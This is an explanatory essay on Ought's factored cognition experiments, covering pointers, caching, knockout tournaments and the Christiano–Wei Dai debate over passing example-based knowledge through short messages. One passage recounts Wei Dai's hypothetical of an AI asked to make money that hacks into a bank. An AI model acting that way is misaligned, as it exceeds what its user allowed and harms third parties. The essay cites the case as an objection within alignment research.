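# Passing examples between workers through short messages and pointers in factored cognition experiments

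## What the workers could see and why examples are hard to send

Factored cognition is a way of solving a hard task by combining many small contributions from workers who do not see the whole. Ought, a non-profit research group, ran experiments on it with human participants between 2018 and 2020. Depending on the experiment, participants exchanged short messages, held labels that stood for text they had not read, or judged a hidden document from a few quoted lines. People can pass on facts and rules fairly well under these conditions because they can write them down. But they learn a good deal of human skill from many cases, and use it well without being able to say what they are using. Whether they can pass on that sort of knowledge through such limited communication is a separate question from whether splitting up a task works in general.

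### Fifteen minutes and a hundred copies

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's introductory page, starts with the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. The person can answer many questions by looking up facts, doing calculations and weighing considerations. A newcomer to the physics probably can't answer a question about spontaneously broken supersymmetry, because 15 minutes is too short to learn the field.

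Now suppose this person can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy is just as able and motivated and also has only 15 minutes, but works so fast that the answer seems to come back at once. Ought calls this one-step amplification. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, there are 10,000 at the second level and a million at the third, but nobody thinks for more than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know which tasks such an arrangement could do and which it still couldn't.

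AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, wanted thinking broken into small recorded steps because people can supervise these steps and a machine learning system can imitate them. In Paul Christiano's training scheme, iterated distillation and amplification, a model learns to copy a person working with helpers, then becomes the helper in the next round.

Here, a worker is a person or model that handles one small piece of the task and does no further work on it. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* describes a hypothetical worker with a computer science degree and no other special knowledge, apart from any instructions and training that the organisers provide beforehand. The worker reads text at a terminal and has 15 minutes to type an answer. A suitable job would be to read three sentences and say whether the first two imply the third,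 or to find one way the first step of a plan could go wrong. Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving math problems by relay*, call such pieces "self-contained". A piece of a hard physics problem is self-contained if somebody could solve it without knowing that the problem was about physics.

Ought recognized that if this worked without limit, any task that now takes years of human learning could be completed without anyone doing the learning. Ought thought it reasonable to expect that this is false, but kept it as a target because aiming for it might lead to systems that scale well in practice.

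### Workspaces, pointers and trees

A worker can see and write only what is in their workspace, which contains a question, notes, sub-questions with their answers, and a reply. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example "What is 351 * 5019?" The worker first asks two sub-questions, 300 * 5019 and 50 * 5019, and the answers 1,505,700 and 250,950 appear underneath. In a final sub-question, the worker asks for the sum of those two numbers and the remaining 5019, then replies with 1,761,669.

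A different worker handles each sub-question in a workspace with the same structure, and may ask further sub-questions. The questions form a tree with the original question at its root. The worker who multiplied 50 by 5019 did not need to know that the larger problem involved 351.

The message limit caps how many characters a worker may read or write. A book is too long to fit, so Ought added pointers. A pointer is a short label, such as #1, that stands for stored content. A worker asked to summarise "the book #1" can pass the label to someone else without reading any of the book, or can open it, which is called unpacking. Long content often unpacks one piece at a time. In Ought's illustration, unpacking #1 shows the first sentence of a novel and #2, a pointer to the rest.

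### Limits on time and limits on characters

Experimenters can keep a worker's contribution small by limiting either time or characters, and the two limits affect examples differently. In most of its early question-splitting sessions, Ought (2018) limited time, generally to 90 seconds per workspace. This made people break up their thinking, but it also made them frantic, and Ought came to suspect that the rush was making the problems unnecessarily hard. It grew more optimistic about limiting characters, for instance by letting a workspace take in and send out at most 400.

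A time limit restricts what a worker sees only indirectly, since a fast reader gets through more. In the relay trial that Goldhaber and Evans describe, each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document and the code that earlier players had left, but notes had no character limit. A character limit directly restricts how much a worker sees, but the worker could still spend an hour thinking about it.

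This makes a large difference to someone trying to learn from examples. In ten minutes, a person could skim dozens of marked sentences and form a possibly accurate impression. Under a 400-character limit, they can study one example as closely as they like but may never see more than four.

### Producing answers and checking them

Ought's early tree-structured sessions were factored generation, in which workers split up the work of producing an answer. A worker asked "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" has to return a list of nouns. In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which workers split up the work of checking an answer. A worker then has to decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the noun question.

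Ought had several reasons for the change. If experts can already produce good answers, rebuilding their ability out of small pieces is wasted effort. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Factored generation needed enormous trees for any task of interest, though evaluation turned out to have the same problem. Finally, in machine learning, a demonstration shows a model one good way to behave, but a model that cannot copy it exactly also needs a measure of which of its attempts came closer. A judgement between two answers provides that measure.

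Evaluation adds two roles, a judge and an expert. The judge has limited access to the source and decides whether an answer or a step of an argument is right. The expert has read the whole source and gives the judge answers or arguments. In the 2019 design, the judge could read at most 650 characters and had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, while one honest expert and one malicious expert offered rival answers. In a later trial on film reviews, Ought (2020) showed each judge a single step of an argument. These arguments ultimately rested on extracts, which were short word-for-word quotations from a text the judge could not see.

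### Knowing an awkward sentence

Example-based knowledge is knowledge that a person has gained from many cases and can apply but cannot fully state as rules. An editor uses it when writing "awk" in the margin beside a clumsy sentence. *Avoiding Awkward Sentences*, a Villanova University handout for students, calls the mark a general criticism and "not a well-defined concept"; it typically means that something about the sentence was off. Students also struggle to describe the problem. When writing tutors press them to be specific, they typically answer that something "isn't quite right" or that the writing feels awkward, according to Northwestern University's *Awk-word-ness* (2012).

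The Villanova handout has three sentences that teachers marked this way. The first is about discrimination in medicine and contains padding such as "because of the fact that". The second is "The best teachers help each student become a better student both academically and emotionally", and the third is "College students have a lot of pressure on them being high achievers." According to the handout, the faults are wordiness, repetition and a dangling modifier (a phrase not clearly attached to the rest of its sentence). The same mark therefore covers three unrelated faults, and a University of Washington guide to teachers' margin comments lists others, including a missing link between two sentences and a poorly chosen preposition.

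These handouts put a fair amount of the editor's knowledge into words, but the rest is harder to convey. "Do not repeat a word" takes only 20 characters to send, but it is a bad rule because writers repeat words on purpose. The Washington guide has a better version, which treats repetition as a fault when it does not emphasise the main idea of the passage. To apply that, a worker has to judge what the main idea is and whether the repetition helps it, which is roughly what the editor was already doing by ear. The Villanova handout likewise recommends reading sentences aloud to find the awkward ones.

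The philosopher Michael Polanyi made a similar point about crafts. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes him as saying that an apprentice who watches and copies a master picks up the craft's rules without noticing, including rules the master could not state. Unlike apprentices, who stay around, Ought's workers leave after 15 minutes and take any half-formed impressions with them.

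A message limit restricts what workers can send each other, but not what they already know. Most fluent readers of English will notice that something is wrong with the sentence about high achievers without being sent the examples that taught them to notice it. The limit becomes a problem when one participant has a concept that the others lack. This would happen if the editor had absorbed a magazine's house style over ten years there and the workers had never read an issue.

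Factored evaluation eases this a little, because the editor could serve as an expert and mark the sentences without ever explaining how. But when two experts disagree about a sentence, the judge still needs a reason to believe one of them. If the reason is that the sentence resembles forty others, the judge needs some way to see those forty.

### Three ways to send an example

The cases fill most of the message, while a label such as "awk" takes up only three characters. Villanova's three sentences total about 340 characters. Under a 400-character limit, they would leave room for little more than a short question, and the worker would have just one instance each of three different faults. An editor with forty cases to convey must summarise them, refer to them by a pointer, or have the worker unpack them piece by piece.

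A summary is short and any worker can read it, but it may omit whatever the sender did not think worth mentioning. This is a serious risk with example-based knowledge, because deciding what to keep requires knowing which features of the cases matter, and the editor cannot fully state them. Quoting an extract avoids paraphrase, but somebody still has to choose the lines. In the film-review trial, Ought found short quotations that were misleading on their own and that a second 200-character quotation could not easily correct, in some cases because the relevant context was scattered through a review that might run to 5,000 characters.

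If the editor stores all forty sentences and sends the pointer #1, the sentences stay intact however many workers pass the pointer along. But workers who only pass it along learn nothing about the house style. The examples may never affect anyone's judgement, because a worker has to decide to open #1 and needs some idea of what it contains to see that opening it would help.

Unpacking shows a worker the actual words a piece at a time, but a cut can hide the fault. Dividing the sentence about students after "on them" leaves two unobjectionable parts, because the fault is in how "being high achievers" attaches to the rest. Dividing the sentence about teachers after its first "student" hides the repetition, because each half then contains the word once. Cutting only between sentences avoids both problems, but it can still hide a fault that lies between one sentence and the next, such as the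 missing link. It also doesn't help workers compare examples across the collection, which is how people learn from cases. A single worker who opened all forty sentences would exceed the character limit many times over, and if forty workers opened one each, they would have to report back in short messages, so the examples would still end up as summaries.

### What Ought asked its workers to do

Ought's 2018 question-splitting sessions with human workers consisted almost entirely of reading comprehension from the SAT, the American college admissions test. The relay players worked on Project Euler, a collection of problems that require both mathematics and code. Later trials used music reviews and film reviews. Ought describes none of these published trials as a test of whether workers could learn a concept from labelled cases, and their results bear on that question only by analogy.

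Ought was aware of the problem despite this gap. Its *A set of tasks for evaluating scalable problem solving* says a good system should be able to work with concepts that no single worker could learn in the time available, and to handle explicitly what people would normally take in as a whole. To test the first ability, it proposes a trial using early exercises from a mathematics textbook, such as showing that there are no "wffs" (well-formed formulas, the grammatical sentences of a logical language) of length 6. This would have tested learning from examples only in part, since a textbook states definitions as well as working through cases.

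## How pointers let workers use examples they never see whole

A worker makes a pointer by putting square brackets around part of a message. For example, a worker who asks "What is 300 * 5019?" can bracket the two numbers. The next worker then sees "What is #1 * #2?" and doesn't know what either number is. In Ought's scheme, typing "View #2" makes 5019 appear in the workspace. The worker can also ask someone else "Is #1 equal to 1?" instead of viewing the number. If the answer is yes, the product is #2, and the worker can reply with that label without knowing what number it stands for.

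Without pointers, workers couldn't sort a list of a million elements, because the list wouldn't fit in the first workspace. Long answers have the same problem. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who presented the project for Ought in spring 2018, gave the example of an inspiring essay about architecture, which would be too long to pass back. With pointers, a worker can reply with a label for an essay that several other people wrote. Some language model systems now keep long texts in named variables for much the same reason.

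### Lists inside messages

Bracketed text can contain more brackets, so a short message can lead to a whole book. Ought's illustration stores a novel as a linked list, in which each item holds a little content and a pointer to the rest. Viewing #2 shows the second sentence and #3, a pointer to what follows. Every view adds text to the workspace, so under a 400-character limit a reader must soon stop and ask a sub-question about the remainder, such as "Does anyone in #4 crash a car?" The worker who gets that question starts with a nearly empty workspace.

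How a collection of examples is arranged affects how many pointers workers must follow to reach one. In a linked list of 1,000 sentences, they have to follow about 1,000 pointers to reach the last one. If each pointer led to two more, each leading to half of the remaining sentences, they could reach any sentence in about ten steps.

The content behind a pointer never changes. A worker who asks for a sorted version of #1 gets a new pointer to the sorted list, and #1 still points to the original. Ought chose this design because it keeps the workers' instructions simple: give the most helpful answer to whoever asked. If workers could overwrite stored content, one person's edit might alter the work of people in a distant part of the tree, and it would be much less clear how to be helpful.

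### Mosaic and Patchwork

Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built Mosaic, a web app in which people create and edit trees of questions with pointers. The first version had no automation and couldn't divide work between users, and Ought initially tried it only in informal sessions with one person at a time. After Zak Miller overhauled it, Mosaic automatically turned any text in square brackets into a pointer, and a scheduler kept two people from working on the same workspace at once.

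Ben Weinstein-Raun wrote Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line program that was meant to give the next version of Mosaic better foundations. A locked pointer in Patchwork appears only as a label such as $12, while an unlocked one appears with its content. A worker can ask a sub-question, rewrite a scratchpad, unlock a pointer or reply. The answer to the first sub-question arrives locked, as $a1, so the worker has to decide whether to read it. Another label, $w1, points to the workspace that produced the answer.

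Since answers arrive locked, a worker can refer to an answer in a new question before anyone has produced it. For example, a worker could ask which stored sentence is closest to a new one, then immediately ask "What mark did the editor give $a1?", and wait only when unlocking the final answer. This saves time, but it also means that failed answers can be passed to later workers. Patchwork has no way to mark an answer as failed, so a later worker might have to multiply 7 by "I can't answer that question".

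### Reusing what a worker did

If a worker acts without opening a pointer, the action can't have depended on the content behind it. The software can therefore record the action and repeat it for any other content. Ought calls this caching.

In Ought's example, a worker has to find the length of a list, given as pointer #1. The worker first asks whether #1 is empty. If it is, the worker replies 0. Otherwise, the worker asks for the list without its first item and gets #2, asks for the length of #2 and gets #3, and replies 1 + #3. Once the software has recorded one workspace for each case, it can count a list of any length with no further human work, whether the items are numbers or awkward sentences.

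Reuse assumes that a worker who sees the same screen always does the same thing, and that different workers would do it too. Stuhlmüller said that people are not identical and that he was pretending they were for simplicity. Small differences on screen also prevent reuse. If each workspace displayed its remaining budget, the software would treat two workspaces that differed only in budget as distinct. To avoid this, Ought considered rounding the budgets to the nearest power of 10 or putting them behind pointers as well.

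Derek Elkins took caching further in Affable, the successor to Patchwork, which can export recorded human actions as fairly readable computer code. Elkins tested it on the lambda calculus, a tiny language made up entirely of functions, in which it is nevertheless possible to express any computation. The test began with a person answering questions about how to evaluate two short expressions:

- (λx.x)(λy.y), which gives a function to another function that returns whatever it receives.
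- (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), which gives two functions to one that keeps the first and discards the other.

Ought reported that the software could then evaluate every later expression by itself, including ones that calculate powers and ones that loop forever. Elkins checked this by reading the recorded behaviour as code.

Two examples were enough because the person answering already knew the rules of the lambda calculus, and the two expressions only had to be varied enough for every rule to come up. The software was repeating explicit steps, so it did not have to work out a concept from examples, as a newcomer to a magazine's house style would.

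When knowledge is stored as examples, caching can automate fetching and pairing them, but it saves almost no work on judging them, which is where workers need the most help. The software can reuse an action widely only if the worker did not look at the content. Suppose a worker opens a new sentence and two stored ones, then picks the stored sentence that is more similar to the new one. The software can reuse that choice only if the same three sentences come up together again, and 1,000 stored sentences can form 499,500 different pairs.

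Much shorter messages would change this. Saunders (2018) pointed out in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that a lookup table could replace a worker whose possible inputs are few enough to list, though such a worker couldn't use knowledge that depends on seeing the whole task. The limits discussed there correspond to roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English, while a 400-character workspace holds around 70.

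### Running any algorithm and finding the right one

Ought argues that workers who have pointers and can ask sub-questions can carry out any computation. One way to show this is to have them simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. Each worker could perform a single step by looking at the current symbol, applying the matching rule, and handing over to the next worker. The tape could be a doubly linked list, in which each cell has pointers to both of its neighbours. A worker would then need to see only one cell and would not have to know what the machine was computing.

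Ought's other route is to have workers act as an interpreter for Scheme, a programming language whose data resembles nested messages. The textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* explains how to write such an interpreter, and Ought thought it would probably be easy to adapt. Elkins's demonstration makes the argument more concrete, because a system that can evaluate every lambda calculus expression can run any algorithm.

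According to Stuhlmüller, the difficulty is in finding a suitable program by putting together short tasks. Pointers and sub-questions are powerful enough to run such a program, so they aren't the reason if a group of workers can't learn a magazine's house style. An editor's ability to recognize a bad sentence is presumably a computation, and a large enough tree of workers could in principle run it. But somebody would first have to write it out as steps, which the editor can't do.

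Stuhlmüller proposed that workers could also look for the program. A worker would ask "What approach should we take to problem #1?", receive pointer #2, and then ask for the result of applying approach #2 to problem #1. A bigger budget for the first question could lead to a completely different approach. He was less sure how to handle concepts that people normally learn over a long period, such as those needed for a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. He suggested starting by translating the relevant parts of the book into large nested structures of pointers that represent what the statements mean. Other workers could then ask whether one statement implies another.

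He acknowledged that this resembled "Good Old-Fashioned AI", the early attempts to build intelligence from explicit symbols and rules. He thought Ought's main advantage was that it could accept enormous computations, because it planned to train a model to approximate their results and never run them in full. That answers the objection that the approach needs too much computation, but it leaves open how to write down what the textbook reader has learned.

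### A tournament among 1,000 sentences

For some uses of examples, finding a program is easy. In a hypothetical case, an editor has marked 1,000 sentences, each 100 characters long, as "awk" or "fine" and stored them behind pointers. The workers have to mark a new sentence of the same length as the editor would, and each worker may read 400 characters.

One simple method is to find the stored sentence that most resembles the new one and copy its mark. A worker can't read all 1,000 stored sentences but can compare two of them with the new one. These three sentences take up 300 characters, and a question such as "Which of #2 and #3 is more like #1 in how it is written?" fits in another 60. The total of 360 leaves room for a short reply.

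The workers can then hold a knockout tournament. In the first round, 24 sentences advance without a comparison and the other 976 meet in 488 pairs, leaving 512 sentences. Nine more rounds reduce these to one. Each comparison eliminates one sentence, so the tournament takes 999 comparisons in 10 rounds. Workers can do all the comparisons in a round at the same time. In total they read about 360,000 characters. One person reading the whole collection would read 100,000, which might take an hour or two.

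Mistakes add up over the rounds. If workers choose the closer sentence 95% of the time, the best match survives all ten rounds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If three independent workers vote on each comparison, the majority is right when all three or exactly two are right, which has probability 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or about 99.3%. The best match then survives about 93% of the time.

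The number of votes per comparison can vary by round. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) describes a knockout method that repeats comparisons more often in later rounds, when few pairs remain and repeats add little work. The last line of the table shows a crude version of this idea applied to the 1,000 sentences.

| Workers per comparison | Total calls | Chance that the best match wins |
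|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | about 60% |
| 3 | 2,997 | about 93% |
| 5 | 4,995 | about 99% |
| 3 in the first three rounds, then 7 | 3,505 | about 98% |

These figures leave out the calls for fetching and pairing sentences, most of which caching could handle. They are also based on the assumption that every comparison is equally hard. In the model that Falahatgar and colleagues use, people choose more reliably when two items are far apart in quality, so most errors would come from comparing items of similar quality. These errors are less damaging than they look, because a sentence that narrowly beats the best match may well have the same mark.

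Caching would have to be turned off for the voting. Three workers judging the same pair see identical workspaces, so with caching on, the software would show the pair to one worker and reuse that answer for the other two votes. The tournament would again take 999 human judgements, and the best match's chance of winning would fall back to 60%.

### When workers do not know what counts as similar

The 95% figure depends on workers knowing which kind of similarity matters. Suppose the new sentence is the one about college students who "have a lot of pressure on them being high achievers". The stored sentences include "Most college students feel pressure to get high marks", marked fine, and "The crew had a long wait on the dock being short of fuel", marked awk. The first is closer in subject, but the second shares the new sentence's fault. Fluent readers who know they are looking for clumsy writing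 will probably choose the second.

House style is harder. Suppose the editor marked "The soup, it must be said, was cold" and passed "The soup was cold, and so was the waiter", for reasons that are obvious after ten years at the magazine but that the editor can't explain. A worker who has never read the magazine gets a new sentence about a lukewarm pudding and can't tell whether to compare the jokes, the commas, the length or the food. The worker needs the examples to learn which features matter, but the tournament uses the examples only after someone has decided that.

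Extra votes don't fix this. If workers are only guessing, the best match has about one chance in a thousand of surviving ten rounds. If they choose correctly 45% of the time, a majority of three is correct only about 43% of the time. The voting figures also assume that workers' errors are independent, but workers who share a mistaken idea of similarity will tend to make the same mistake on the same pair.

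Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, studied a similar tournament. A language model wrote several solutions to a problem, then compared them in pairs, with repeated votes, until one was left. They proved that the chance of a wrong final answer can be made as small as desired if the model has some chance of producing a correct solution and does better than a coin toss when comparing any correct solution with any incorrect one.

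Their experiments are consistent with this. They used two models together on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and raised accuracy from 45% to 55% by increasing the number of candidate solutions to 64. They then selected the questions on which the models had produced both right and wrong solutions and had usually compared them correctly. In new trials on these questions, accuracy rose from 55% to 80%.

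Chen and colleagues suggest that comparing helps with engineering problems because the model can set two chains of reasoning side by side. On a knowledge-heavy subject such as philosophy, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may perform at chance or worse when comparing. House style looks more like philosophy, since seeing two sentences about soup together does not show why the editor objects to one of them.

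Chen and colleagues also tried a league, which scores each candidate by its average result against several opponents instead of eliminating it after one loss. This can help when workers consistently misjudge a few pairs. It won't help if they use the wrong idea of similarity throughout, because the wrong sentence will then have the best average too.

Workers could use the marks to test an idea of similarity. They would take a stored sentence, hide its mark, run the tournament among the other 999, and see whether the winner's mark matches the hidden one. Doing this for all 1,000 sentences would take 998,000 comparisons per idea, or 49,900 for a sample of 50. That is a lot of work, but possible. However, somebody has to put the idea into words first, and it has to fit in the 100 characters that the three sentences leave free, unless workers can split the comparison itself into smaller questions.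 If the editor's preference is hard to put into words, workers may test hundreds of rules without finding it.

### Errors in content that nobody reads

Workers who pass on content without reading it also pass on any errors in it. Vaniver (2019), writing on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a tree that has to produce a 300-page report when each answer can be at most a page long. Workers could get around the limit by collating pages that others wrote, but Vaniver objects that this leaves no "holistic oversight" and allows "garbage to be moved around without being caught" if the workers can't read what they are passing. Vaniver also objects that workers on separate branches can't talk to each other, so someone who finds a problem in one part of a design can't directly tell whoever is working on another part.

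Suppose the editor accidentally mismarked 20 of the 1,000 sentences in the collection. A person reading the whole collection might notice that one sentence is marked "awk" while five very similar ones are marked "fine". In the tournament, a mismarked sentence can win every round without anyone seeing those five together, and the new sentence then gets the same wrong mark.

Any worker with a pointer to content they haven't read can ask someone else to open it and check, and many workers can inspect a long text a piece at a time. Ought proposes a command, Reflect, that returns a pointer to the entire tree of workspaces, so workers can ask how others reached an answer. In another Ought design, workspaces stay open after someone has replied, and correcting one flags for review any workspaces that relied on it.

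Patchwork has only a weak version of this. Workers can pass around and inspect trees of workspaces, but the record does not show when someone unlocked a pointer. A person checking the marks could see that 1,000 examples were available but not whether anyone had read them.

Ought expected reasoning about a large computation to be hard when nobody can see more than a small part of it, probably for the same reasons that make the original task hard. Inspectors can easily catch a blank entry, a missing mark or a sentence in the wrong language, since each is visible by itself. But an inspector who opens the sentence about cold soup and finds "awk" beside it has to know the house style to tell whether the mark is a mistake.

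## Whether splitting a task loses knowledge learned from examples

Many people who grew up speaking both English and French can translate a sentence without knowing how they do it. Wei Dai, who debated Christiano's scheme with him at length in 2018, used translation to argue that workers can't divide certain human abilities among themselves. Christiano restated the argument in general terms. A person who has seen many pairs (x, f(x)), such as English phrases with their French translations, has learned to predict f(x) for a new x. They may be able to use this knowledge only by reading a whole sentence and noticing what French comes to mind, and if they can't see the steps involved, they can't assign them to other people.

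The premise is at least partly true. A translator can state some rules, such as that most French adjectives follow the noun, but would struggle to write down the rest of what they know. The conclusion is less secure, because someone who can't explain their knowledge can still apply it to shorter inputs. A bilingual worker who sees only "the bank" can say that it might be "la banque", where people keep money, or "la berge", the side of a river. But they can't see that the rest of the sentence is about sitting down and watching boats, which would show that "la berge" is right. So splitting mainly threatens what a person knows about how distant parts of a sentence affect each other, and the question is whether other workers can restore it.

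### Dividing the sentence anyway

Christiano agreed that people can't break down some of their abilities, but proposed to keep dividing tasks anyway. Translations would get worse because no translator would look at the whole sentence. After enough rounds, the workers might know no French and could only suggest things like consulting a dictionary. He called such a worker an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

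The missing context in his scheme is partly deliberate. He wanted each question to split into simpler ones, and he defined the complexity of a question Q as −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that a random process produces Q. Half the time, this process picks a question, splits it into N pieces and returns one of them. A piece's probability is therefore at least 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all the questions that could lead to it. If the original question makes up no more than 1/(2N) of that total, the piece is more probable than the original, and so simpler.

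With 16 pieces, this definition requires that no original question have more than a 1 in 32 chance of being the source of a piece, so each piece has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original. Christiano had in mind pieces like "When did [a] happen?", which could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. He was sure that this wasn't the right definition, and a piece can also be simpler for other reasons. The definition also conflicts with what a translator needs, because a worker who gets "the bank" would like to know which sentence it came from, but the piece counts as simple because they can't tell.

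Christiano thought the loss might be acceptable if the workers learned to use outside sources well, including human experts. The system could store what it learned from these sources, and could hold as much this way as a model trained in the ordinary way. He accepted that the group would never have the expertise to solve certain problems, including some that individual people can solve. He cared more about whether the group would keep getting more capable as workers were added or get stuck.

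Wei Dai answered in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that if the workers can do little except follow literal instructions, it isn't clear why they should do the learning, when a machine learning model could learn from the same sources directly. Consulting human experts also brings back the original problem. If the workers send an expert long passages, they lose the protection that short messages were meant to provide, and if they send fragments, the expert can't use most of what they know. Dictionaries avoid this, but only for knowledge that somebody has written down.

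The essay is mainly about splitting up requests, a more basic skill than translation. People learn it largely from experience, because they have to work out what the other person meant. Someone with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous. Workers who see only fragments may therefore read requests too literally, and everyone further down the tree will then answer the wrong questions. Wei Dai's example was an AI that is asked to make some money and hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that its user would object.

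Christiano replied that a competent system would probably avoid a mistake this easy to spot. He called the essay a reasonable but not decisive objection. The bank is a weak example because "don't steal" is a very easy rule to state. An editor's request to "make this sound like us" would be a better test, because workers who don't know the house style won't know what to ask each other.

### Translating through phrases and meanings

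Wei Dai then set the harder target of translating at least as well as the best machine translator, a program that had learned from pairs of sentences. The only way Wei Dai could see to do this was for the workers to imitate that program at a very low level, each acting as a "human transistor" and ignoring everything they knew about translation, including what the words meant. This would work in principle, because workers with pointers can run any algorithm, but there would then be no reason to use people who speak French.

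Christiano said that the workers could outperform the program with a different method. They would turn the source text into a representation of its meaning, then turn that into the target language. They would ask whether a phrase was likely to be an idiom, or whether its meaning followed from the meanings of its parts by a rule of grammar. They could also search a database for sentences with a similar construction and check whether a proposed meaning fitted how people used that construction.

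Wei Dai asked to see one path through such a tree, for a 20-word sentence that begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still". Christiano's first worker goes through every way of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, the worker asks what the left part could mean and how plausible each meaning is, asks the same about the right part, and then asks what each pair of meanings could mean when combined. One cut, after "class", separates the subject from the rest of the sentence.

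Christiano said that working through the whole tree would be exponentially slow. If the workers start afresh for every phrase, each extra word triples the number of questions, so a 20-word sentence leads to 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion. But the sentence contains only 210 stretches of consecutive words, and there are only 1,330 ways in total to cut these stretches in two. If the workers answer once for each stretch and keep three possible meanings for each, they have to judge 1,330 × 9 = 11,970 pairs of meanings, which is a lot of work for one sentence but feasible for a large group.

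Judging what is plausible is harder. Wei Dai picked the sentence because it is subtly ambiguous. It could mean that some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still and others could, or that the undisciplined children in general tended not to sit still. Wei Dai noticed the second meaning just by reading the sentence. Christiano thought the workers might need to find it by searching a very large database for this way of speaking, or by going through nearby meanings that a speaker could have confused with the first.

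Christiano's confidence came largely from a verbal game in which someone names a task that seems hard to divide and he suggests a way to divide it. He found it very hard to get stuck. This is some evidence that people can usually think of a next question to ask, but much weaker evidence that thousands of workers would produce a good translation by combining the answers.

Wei Dai also pointed out that this method requires the workers to use linguistics. Computers had learned to translate from examples, but as far as Wei Dai knew, none had learned to apply linguistics well enough to match that ability. Similarly, a model might learn to predict a property of a molecule directly from measurements, while workers who divided up the problem would have to simulate quantum mechanics, or work it out first if they didn't know it.

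Christiano agreed that his scheme works only when learning all the sub-tasks isn't much harder than learning the task itself. He thought the workers would have to find whatever pattern let the model make its predictions, but wouldn't need quantum mechanics. Sometimes the pattern would be opaque and just happen to work. That is close to Wei Dai's premise, because it means that some useful knowledge has no readable steps. They still disagreed about whether workers could find and use such patterns.

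### Learning from a bad translation

Workers might still rebuild a skill gradually if they could learn from their mistakes, such as a batch of bad translations that a customer sends back. During neural network training, an algorithm traces each error back to the connections that contributed to it and adjusts them. Wei Dai asked what the equivalent would be for a tree of workers.

Saunders suggested giving the workers background notes and having other workers revise these notes after each complaint. Wei Dai doubted that the workers revising the notes could tell what to change. If a sentence has two possible meanings, one large group of workers might estimate how likely the first is while another group estimates how likely the second is. When the system picks the wrong meaning, the error could be anywhere in either group's work. A programmer fixing translation software would check whether each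 intermediate result sounded sensible, but the workers can't do this because they see too little of the sentence.

Saunders replied that they could start from the correct translation and work backwards. At each workspace, someone would ask how the answers to the sub-questions should have differed, then pass those corrections down. Each workspace needs attention only once per round, so a round takes about as much work as the original translation. It might take many rounds, though, and trying combinations of corrections could make the total work grow exponentially.

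He illustrated this with a vase. The workers look in a database for anything about the vase, find nothing, and the vase breaks. They then record that vases are breakable, so the next time they look, they find the record and know to be careful. This works well because the lesson is only three words long. When an editor rejects a worker's verdict on a sentence about soup, the workers learn that the verdict was wrong, but they still have to work out the lesson.

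Christiano expected to add the failed case to a database and trust whatever procedure makes decisions from it, rather than repair trees in this way. Wei Dai asked what would happen if the workers lacked a concept such as implicature (what a speaker suggests without saying). It seemed they would have to invent part of linguistics. Christiano answered that an ordinary trained system copes without doing scientific research, and that the workers should use the same mechanism, whatever it is.

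He admitted that finding it would take some trial and error. If someone puts a random circuit of 20 logic gates in a box and shows you only its inputs and outputs, at some point you can only guess and check. Saunders also said it would be too slow for every worker to consult every case stored in the database. If each of the 1,330 cuts in the sentence about the children needed a tournament among 1,000 stored examples, the workers would make about 1.3 million comparisons to translate one sentence. They could summarise the examples, but then they would lose details that nobody knew were important.

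### How much a worker can read

The importance of Wei Dai's argument depends on the size of the pieces. Saunders called the person doing a worker's job an overseer and distinguished two kinds. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much of the input as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only messages from a finite list and must pass along anything longer unread.

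Christiano had proposed the narrow limit for security, and guessed that 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Saunders worked out roughly what a worker could see at each size:

| What the worker sees | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a list of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
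| Greyscale pixels with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Ordinary English goes further than random words because most combinations of words never occur.

A worker at the lower limit couldn't read the 12-word sentence about college students being high achievers, while a worker at the upper limit could compare it with the 14-word sentence about teachers and have 12 words left for a question. Someone with 15 minutes and no character limit could read around 200 of the editor's 1,000 marked sentences. Ought's 400-character workspace is in between, and at Saunders's rate it allows about 10⁵⁵ possible messages.

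A low-bandwidth worker can receive only a finite number of possible inputs, so a lookup table of one person's responses could replace the worker. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could do it. He no longer thought of the low-bandwidth version as an AI learning to reason from humans. People would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that.

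The table would still contain some knowledge learned from examples. If the person filling it in has a good ear, it will record which ten-word phrases sound wrong to them, even if they can't explain why. It won't cover faults that only appear in longer passages. So the lookup-table argument doesn't show that workers with short messages lose everything they learned from examples. They keep their judgements of small pieces, but have to rebuild any judgement that depends on more text than they can see.

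Saunders also suggested that researchers could train the workers beforehand. Wei Dai found it hard to imagine training that didn't amount to telling people to execute an algorithm someone had written. Under a 400-character limit, the training could be simpler, with workers reading back issues of the magazine for a month and then judging whole sentences by whether they sound right. The same reading would help workers much less if they could only see ten words, because they would rarely see a whole sentence.

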